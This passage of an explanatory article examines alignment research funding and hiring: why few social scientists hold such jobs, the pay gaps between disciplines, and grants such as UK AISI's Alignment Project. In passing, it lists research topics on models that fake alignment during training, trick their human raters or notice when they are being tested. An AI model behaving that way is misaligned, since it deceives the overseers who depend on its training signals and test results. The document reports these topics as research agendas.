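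Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team before he joined UK AISI, and he continued to argue for research on people. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which he co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that human judgements matter at every stage of alignment training but remain "strikingly under-examined". In an online discussion of debate, Irving also said he hoped for more experiments with human participants.

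Yet Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, started with six research areas, none of them in social science. They are learning theory, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that still work as it becomes more capable), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Some of the oversight work could involve experiments on people. But Irving told 80,000 Hours that he was betting heavily on theory, partly because the labs do hardly any and partly because AI can speed it up, since a computer can check a proof. AI can't speed up experiments on people as much, because a human judge still needs ten minutes to read a debate.

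Resolution could easily afford some psychologists on its grant from Coefficient Giving. Its first six research areas show that even a sympathetic employer with plenty of money may put other research first. Irving may still be interested in social science, since Resolution has said it may add more areas.

AI has progressed enough that people no longer have to play the debaters, which has weakened one of the original reasons for the experiments. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk that credits Irving, Askell and Barnes, presents a research agenda in which AI systems debate and a human moderates. In a 2023 Anthropic plan, the judge could also be an AI.

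There is still a case for using people. Irving says that models' accuracy drops sharply after a few steps of back-and-forth argument, while people can debate for hours. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when a task is hard to check, human approval doesn't show that the answer is right. Debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Replacing the human judge with a model trained on human judgements might only reproduce the judge's mistakes.

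### Two jobs a year, or thousands?

Some social scientists took the article's title to mean that AI safety had jobs for people like them. Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, disagreed in a forum post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. Gates thought the kind of job the article described had perhaps zero to two openings a year, for people near the top of quantitative cognitive science who could program and were used to working with machine learning researchers. At that rate, at most 14 jobs would have opened in the seven years since the article.

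Gates was close to the ideal candidate, having run an experiment with thousands of participants and worked with computer scientists at Berkeley. After several years of looking for a role, Gates could name three organisations that had recruited for this kind of work: OpenAI, the nonprofit Ought, and DeepMind, which had one opening. Gates advised most other social scientists to retrain for technical research or to consider policy, operations or community building.

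Gates also found the work unappealing, because making people imitate AI systems as closely as possible had little to do with understanding how people think, which is what had drawn Gates to psychology. If other psychologists feel the same way, some would turn down these jobs even at a high salary.

People who replied made several objections:

- One reviewer said Gates had confused the jobs that exist with the research the world needs. Alignment might need 100 excellent social scientists even if nobody was offering to pay them.
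- Another reader thought the field could absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years, including people in government, defence and companies.
- A lawyer who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government had found sociologists extremely useful. The lawyer said there were opportunities for them, but that people usually found these through personal contacts.
- A reader who worked on governance wanted more economists, historians and political scientists, though he later agreed that general skills probably matter more than a degree in any of these subjects.

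The estimate of 5,000 works out to about 170 people a year, roughly 100 times Gates's figure, but Gates was counting jobs that someone would pay for now, mostly in technical research. The reader was predicting what a much larger field ought to have, and included people who would explain research to officials. Gates accepted that the post was about the near term. Nobody in the exchange blamed low salaries for the shortage.

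### What the jobs require

An applicant for DeepMind's job running human experiments told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, and included no questions about research on people. An experimental psychologist without those skills might have failed before anyone asked about her experiments.

The filter may have been less strict than it sounds. Someone involved in hiring for DeepMind's alignment teams said that a candidate could do badly in the coding interview and still get a job if their reasoning elsewhere was excellent. But they said some knowledge of machine learning mattered, because people who don't know how AI systems work in practice tend to reach wrong conclusions about them. DeepMind's interest in human judgement also didn't always lead it to look for social scientists. *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* says that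 the uncertainties "are about humans, not just ML", but it is an advert for a machine learning researcher.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Economic Impacts* job requires at least five years in a quantitative job and experience of running experiments with Python and the database language SQL. A doctorate in economics or another social science is only "a plus". Many quantitative social scientists could meet these requirements without knowing how to train a model, but most ethnographers or historians couldn't meet them. One job board listed OpenAI's Trustworthy AI job, which deals partly with public input into models' values, under software engineering and data science. A political scientist searching by discipline would probably have missed it.

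Google DeepMind has advertised for an AI ethics specialist to join a team of philosophers, political scientists, computer scientists and others whose work includes value alignment. Some projects in Resolution's philosophy jobs are mainly conceptual, such as working out what honesty means for a model. Gates cites the Cooperative AI Foundation as an example of technical research with a social science focus, which suits people who already work closely with computer scientists.

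These adverts are too few to show what share of social science jobs require machine learning, but they suggest that the skills employers ask for vary a lot, and that jobs running experiments that combine people with models have the most technical requirements. Those requirements could be sensible, because someone who studies how judges respond to AI debaters needs to be able to tell whether a strange result comes from the judges or from the model.

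Pay in these jobs is closer to an engineer's than to a typical social scientist's. At Anthropic, the midpoint of the pay range for an economist is twice the median that companies pay people with social science doctorates. Resolution appears to pay philosophers and engineers on the same scale. The salaries in its research engineer listing on effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* start at $236,000 for in-person work and match those in its philosophy advert. A new humanities PhD who expected $74,000 from a company would earn $162,000 more at Resolution's lowest in-person level.

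Equal pay scales remove much of the savings that employers are supposed to get from hiring social scientists. A university can hire a psychologist for much less than an engineer, but an employer that pays the same salary to everyone at the same level saves nothing by hiring the psychologist instead.

### The cost of experiments on people

Even a researcher on a low salary can need an expensive experiment. Suppose a psychologist on a postdoc salary of $65,000 wants to run 500 debates. If each debate takes two experts two hours at $50 an hour, the debaters cost $100,000. Paying a judge $20 for an hour on each debate adds $10,000. The hours and hourly rates are invented, but with these figures the participants cost $110,000, more than the psychologist, and the whole project costs $175,000.

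Anthropic's minimum salary for an alignment engineer is $350,000. The psychologist's salary is less than a fifth of that, but her whole project costs half as much as the engineer's salary alone. The engineer also needs computing power, which would widen the gap again. Costs can also rise during the research, because a new task may require new debaters or time to retrain the old ones.

Using debate to train an advanced AI could cost far more. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out needing tens of millions of short interactions with people. At ten minutes each and $20 an hour, ten million would cost about $33 million, close to the total funding in the first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project. The project's usual maximum grant of £1 million would pay for about 400,000 interactions. Unlike a university, a lab could afford all ten million for a flagship model.

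### Social science under other names

Part of the shortage may come from how people label research. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which also takes account of the system's effects on everyone else. A trading system that makes its owner rich by destabilising a market would be directly aligned but not socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit see AI governance as an important part of achieving social alignment, so an economist who studies it may well be counted as governance staff.

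*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) defines alignment more broadly, to include research on how people interact with AI, such as who uses a system and whether it works from the user's point of view. By that definition, many researchers in human-computer interaction already work on alignment.

The count can change greatly with the definition used. If one in ten of the 489 FTEs McAleese listed in non-technical organisations were social scientists whose work counted as alignment, the total would rise from 13 to about 62. Some social scientists are also easy to miss because they work in technical teams. A count of OpenAI's staff by job title would probably have included Ouyang as a machine learning researcher.

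But relabelling can't fix the problem Irving and Askell described. A political scientist's work on AI treaties may be valuable, but calling it alignment wouldn't tell us whether people can spot a lie in a long technical argument. Labels explain some of the small headcount, but not why so few people run experiments on human judges.

### Pay, demand or job requirements?

Gates described a few social science jobs with strong competition for each. If low pay were the main obstacle, employers would have vacancies they couldn't fill. Higher salaries would attract more applicants, but employers would still hire only as many people as they had jobs for.

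Job requirements affect who gets hired more than how many jobs there are. If DeepMind had dropped its coding interview, an experimental psychologist would have had a better chance, but there would still have been one opening. Requirements could matter more if they led employers to overlook projects that don't need machine learning, such as the all-human debates Irving and Askell proposed.

That leaves demand as the most likely explanation. A social scientist can't easily replace an engineer on an interpretability project, so low salaries give employers little reason to hire social scientists. Employers will hire them only if they want research on people, and most have preferred to work on models.

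This seems to be changing. UK AISI wants researchers to find ways to combine the judgements of many fallible people, for example through group deliberation or with AI as a thinking partner. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) brought the subject to the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting.

Pay may matter more for the few people who have both sets of skills. A computational cognitive scientist who could earn $350,000 at a lab would give up $285,000 a year to study human judges as a postdoc. In the exponential model from earlier, with its invented average of $100,000, about 6 per cent of people would accept that loss. Universities may therefore struggle to keep the people best qualified to run these experiments, even though social scientists in general are inexpensive to hire.

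## Which disciplines have field-building grants paid for?

A field-building grant is money for bringing people into a field, through a fellowship, a training programme or an open call for research. Most of the large ones in alignment have supported people who run experiments on models. The clearest exception is UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its call covered research areas from cryptography to cognitive science and received more than 800 applications, mostly for work at ordinary academic pay.

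### Fellowships

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, made the first large set of AI safety grants in 2015. It gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 projects. Many recipients were computer scientists, but others were economists, lawyers and philosophers. Most kept their existing university posts, so they took no pay cut.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started a fellowship only for doctoral students in machine learning, which paid $40,000 a year plus tuition. Companies would have paid far more, but these students had already chosen a doctorate, so their alternative until they graduated was an ordinary student stipend rather than a company salary.

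Two smaller fellowships recruited from outside machine learning. PIBBSS pairs researchers who study natural and social systems, such as brains or economies, with mentors in alignment. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. Even a modest stipend can match philosophers' outside offers. Finding alignment work after the fellowship was the harder problem, because employers had few such posts for philosophers at the time.

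MATS Research has trained many more people, around 100 a year according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). Most of its fellows work on empirical agendas, so those it has placed have mostly added to empirical research.

The Anthropic Fellows programme leads more directly to a highly paid job. Early fellows received $2,100 a week, and Anthropic hired over 40 per cent of fellows full-time, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a second-hand source. The chance of a job can be worth more than the stipend. A new computer science PhD who spent six months on the programme instead of earning $180,000 a year at a company would lose about $35,000. But a 40 per cent chance of a job at $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers, would add an expected $68,000 over the company salary in the first year, excluding shares.

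That calculation overstates the programme's value to anyone Anthropic would have hired anyway. A mathematician who couldn't pass Anthropic's engineering interviews would receive the same weekly stipend but have a much smaller chance of being hired.

### Equal stipends and unequal pay cuts

Fellowships usually pay everyone the same, whatever they studied. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, has instead used a rule of thumb of offering new grantees about 70 per cent of what they would probably earn in industry. A reader who quoted this rule in a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked why the fund didn't use academic pay instead. One answer in the discussion was that universities also reward professors with prestige and tenure, while the fund can offer only money.

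The table shows the pay cut a new PhD would take under each of these two rules and in a university postdoc, compared with working for a company at the median salary for her discipline. The stipend is converted to a yearly rate.

| New PhD | Company salary | Pay cut as a postdoc | Pay cut on $2,100 a week | Pay cut on 70% of industry pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | $180,000 | $110,000 (61%) | $70,800 (39%) | $54,000 (30%) |
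| Mathematics | $150,000 | $80,000 (53%) | $40,800 (27%) | $45,000 (30%) |
| Social sciences | $129,000 | $64,000 (50%) | $19,800 (15%) | $38,700 (30%) |

A flat stipend costs the funder the same for every discipline, but computer scientists give up the most pay to accept it. Under the 70 per cent rule, everyone gives up the same proportion of their pay, so the funder pays the whole difference between disciplines. A humanities PhD with a company offer of $74,000 would gain about $35,000 a year from the flat stipend but lose $22,000 under the 70 per cent rule.

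In the exponential model from earlier, with its invented average of $100,000, about half the computer scientists would accept the flat stipend, compared with 82 per cent of the social scientists. If pay decided who became a fellow, flat stipends should attract disproportionately many social scientists. But the large programmes have mostly trained empirical researchers, which suggests that admissions criteria and mentors' interests matter more. Many applicants are also students without a company offer, so their real pay cut is much smaller than the table implies.

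### What Coefficient Giving has asked for

Coefficient Giving's grants have grown so quickly that older figures are a poor guide to its current spending. Its technical safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, according to the job advert *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a broader total that includes security and field-building. That total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

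Two rough estimates suggest that most 2024 funding for technical research went to empirical work. Longterm Wiki estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on AI safety that year, 68 per cent of it (about $34 million) on evaluations and benchmarks. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted around $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. If both are right, evaluations received nearly three times as much. Neither estimate separates theory from experiments within alignment. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

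Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) shows the funder's priorities more clearly. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and it marked some as favourites and others as areas where it would set a high bar. The table sorts the areas by the kind of work they involve.

| Kind of work | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
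| Experiments on models | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Theory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual research and entirely new approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Social science | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experimental areas include finding inputs that make a model misbehave, testing whether models pretend to be aligned during training, and reading a network's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. A psychologist could study one of the areas, AI systems that trick their human raters, but the call presents it as a question about the models.

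The favourite theoretical area was estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour. If a model fails once in ten million uses, a developer who tests it a million times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Researchers aim to use the structure of the model's internal activity to estimate the risk without waiting for a failure.

These counts describe what Open Philanthropy asked for, which may differ from how it spent the money. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million, so one theory grant could have been as large as a hundred of the smallest experimental grants combined.

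Open Philanthropy explained its choices without mentioning wages. It said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well and wasn't meant to rank the most important research. It also thought safety methods for AI far beyond human ability probably require a more principled theory, but warned that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce anything practical. Pay could still have influenced its choices indirectly, through its trouble hiring technical grantmakers.

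The call didn't cap salaries or set a pay scale. Applicants could request salaries for themselves and their collaborators, usually for projects lasting six months to two years. New professors could also request money to start a lab. The smallest grant would cover a postdoc's $70,000 salary for more than eight months, but a $425,000 salary, the midpoint for an Anthropic alignment researcher, for only six weeks.

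Theory's share has probably risen since then. In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit with four of its first six research areas in theory or philosophy. That grant may have done more for theorists than a decade of fellowships, since its maximum is four times what the technical safety team granted in all of 2024.

### Work that attracts no applications

Coefficient Giving has said that it and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work on advanced AI they would like to support. Its examples include writing better specifications of how models should behave, detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real use, and developing technology to verify international treaties. Most of these gaps are in policy, security and engineering rather than theoretical alignment research, so they aren't evidence of a shortage of mathematicians.

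The technical safety team's few grantmakers, by contrast, had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals in 2025. The team wanted more staff so it could keep its open call running longer. Researchers evidently apply in large numbers when a funder describes problems they already know how to work on.

Coefficient Giving sometimes has to look for founders for the missing projects itself, which suggests that offering money isn't enough when nobody has a suitable project in mind. A founder may also want a higher salary, but the funder describes the difficulty as finding the right person and shaping the project around her strengths.

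### The Alignment Project

UK AISI built the Alignment Project around areas that it thought the field underrated, and published an agenda for each of eleven:

- Six are mainly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and guarantees for reinforcement learning.
- Four are mainly empirical: interpretability, benchmarks, post-training, and AI control.
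- One is cognitive science.

Theory made up over half of the Alignment Project's research areas, compared with two of the 21 in Open Philanthropy's call. The project had no official preference between theory and experiments, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), and it accepted non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities.

UK AISI advised readers to go straight to the questions for their own discipline, which may have mattered as much as the money. Myers found that medical researchers need a lot of extra funding to move even slightly away from their usual topics. UK AISI made the move smaller by stating alignment problems in terms that cryptographers and economists already use, so they didn't first have to become machine learning researchers.

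The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

The project began with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. Its 60 awards averaged £450,000 each. At that average, the original budget would have paid for only 33, so UK AISI found more proposals worth funding than it could have afforded at first.

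### Who won

Funders and host institutions have described eight of the awards in some detail. UK AISI presented three, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four that went to researchers in Canada. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, a German AI research centre, announced the eighth.

| Recipient | Project | Source of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Machine learning |
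| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them | Machine learning |
| Bergemann, Yale, and Morris, MIT | Rules and incentives for controlling AI | Economics |
| Jin, Toronto | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Game theory |
| Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | Making the results of training more predictable | Physics |
| Kahn, Toronto | Using simulated particle physics to test theories of how AI learns | Physics |
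| Kong, Alberta | Whether corrective training can be trusted | Statistics |
| Jiang, Alberta | Estimating the probability of very rare failures | Statistics |

Six of the eight use methods from outside machine learning. That is a much larger share than in Open Philanthropy's list of areas, but UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the awards, so the eight are probably more varied than the full 60. None of the eight is in cognitive science, although UK AISI lists it among the winners' fields.

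Some of these projects provide something that alignment researchers would be unlikely to have. Kahn's simulated physics data comes from known equations, so researchers can check whether a model has learned the quantities that produced the data. They can't do this with internet text, because nobody knows what the right answer would be. Bergemann and Morris want to study memory. A developer can build an AI system that forgets what it has seen, which an employer can't make a worker do, so economists can consider an option that their usual models of people leave out.

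According to Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, the economists Bergemann and Morris circulated a working paper with Andrew Koh in 2026 on how to govern an agent whose abilities and goals its overseer can't fully observe. Its title, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, closely matches that of their award, although they may have begun the work before they received the money.

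Classifying awards by method would overstate how many people the project recruited from other disciplines. Jin, Kong and Jiang brought game theory and statistics to alignment, but they had already joined the wider field of AI. All three hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are posts for AI researchers.

### What 800 applications show

The response is good evidence that many academics will work on alignment without a large pay rise. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with their host institution for the whole project, so most would keep their jobs and take little or no pay cut, like the professors on the NSF programme described earlier.

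The number is large compared with the existing field. McAleese counted 13 FTEs in theory and formal methods. If one application in ten came from a theorist (an invented share), there would have been about 80 of them. Many would have worked on the project part-time, and some of the applications must have been weak, but there would still seem to be many more interested theorists than you would guess from the headcounts.

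However, applying for a grant is a much smaller commitment than changing careers. The first stage required only a short expression of interest, and academics apply for many grants they don't expect to win. A mathematician may be glad to spend a year on an alignment problem with her students but not want to leave her department for a nonprofit, even at twice her salary. The applications show that people will change topic, but they are little evidence of how much pay would persuade them to change employer.

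Some applicants may hardly have changed topic. A cryptographer who studies how to verify someone else's computation, for example, could easily describe that work as alignment. The timing may also have helped, because UK AISI was accepting applications in 2025, when American agencies were trying to cut what they paid universities for research. Academics therefore had more reason than usual to look for other money.

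Besides pay, the project gave winners access to cloud computing and to researchers on UK AISI's alignment team. Each shortlisted applicant worked with one of these researchers, typically for three weeks, before submitting a full proposal. For someone new to alignment, that advice could make up for the shortage of mentors that keeps small agendas from growing.

UK AISI offered all of these attractions to everyone, so the first round doesn't show which ones drew applicants. To measure the effect of pay, a funder could invite proposals on the same problem at two different salaries and compare who applied. The Alignment Project drew a large response despite low academic pay, but without that comparison, it's unclear how much larger the response would have been at higher pay.

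### How grant rules pass on pay gaps

Some funders let the researcher's employer set the salary. The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, including salaries, pensions and payroll taxes, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* sets no salary limit. When applicants asked for suggested salaries, UK AISI referred them to that guidance. It also said that asking for more money wouldn't reduce their chances if they could justify the amount.

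Universities pay grant staff on their usual scales, so pay gaps between disciplines carry over to grant-funded posts. If computer scientists at an American university cost 20 per cent more than mathematicians, the same award buys a sixth less of their time. The pay gap between universities and labs has a much larger effect. If overheads add 20 per cent to salaries and there are no other costs, £27 million would pay for 450 years of work by postdocs on £50,000, but only about 71 years at the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for alignment researchers.

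Overheads are the costs of running an institution, such as buildings and administration, that don't belong to any one project. Funders differ widely in how much they contribute:

| Funder | Overhead on a project with $100,000 of salaries and no other direct costs |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | At most $10,000 |
| UK AISI, simplest option | $20,000 |
| US National Institutes of Health, average | About $35,000 |
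| US government, highest negotiated rates | Over $60,000 |

Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets the 10 per cent limit, and OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* sets the same limit for universities in one of its grant programmes. The average for the National Institutes of Health comes from its 2023 spending of $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overheads (NIH, 2025). Some universities have negotiated rates of more than 60 per cent with the government, according to NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025).

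A university that receives $10,000 towards overheads of $35,000 must cover the other $25,000 itself. It may accept this more readily for a theorist, who needs little beyond an office, than for a team that needs servers or a psychologist who needs rooms and staff for experiments on people. Low limits on overheads could therefore slightly favour theory. UK AISI's simplest option works the other way, because it pays overheads at 20 per cent of labour costs. A university receives £20,000 for a researcher on £100,000 and £10,000 for one on £50,000, even if their offices cost the same.

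Short grants are a bigger problem for people without permanent jobs. Alignment Project awards were meant to last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if UK AISI paid for them directly. Each of the Canadian projects received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The ELLIS Institute did better, receiving enough money for five full-time researchers for two years.

A computer scientist who left a $180,000 company job for a one-year post at $70,000, then spent three months looking for work, would lose $110,000 during the grant and $45,000 afterwards. A mathematician who left a $150,000 company job for the same post would lose $80,000 and then $37,500. A tenured professor in either discipline would lose nothing. Short grants therefore mostly attract people with secure academic jobs and increase the pay cut for everyone else.

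UK AISI's grant terms make it hard to hire. It expected projects to start about two weeks after the funding agreement, and applicants pointed out that this left no time to recruit. UK AISI agreed that they could allow for recruitment in their plans. But its grants can't cover a four-year doctorate, which is how universities usually train newcomers to a subject.

Winners also cannot count on another award from the same source. The UK government announced the first grants in February 2026 and said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it still expected to run other academic grants. Members of its alignment team left that year to found Resolution, which may have made it harder to find advisers for another set of projects.

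The rules also favour people who already have the right skills. The Alignment Project doesn't pay for training, and UK AISI warned that career changers without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win grants. A logician who needed six months to learn machine learning would have to support herself or apply elsewhere, for example to the programme Open Philanthropy ran for career changers.
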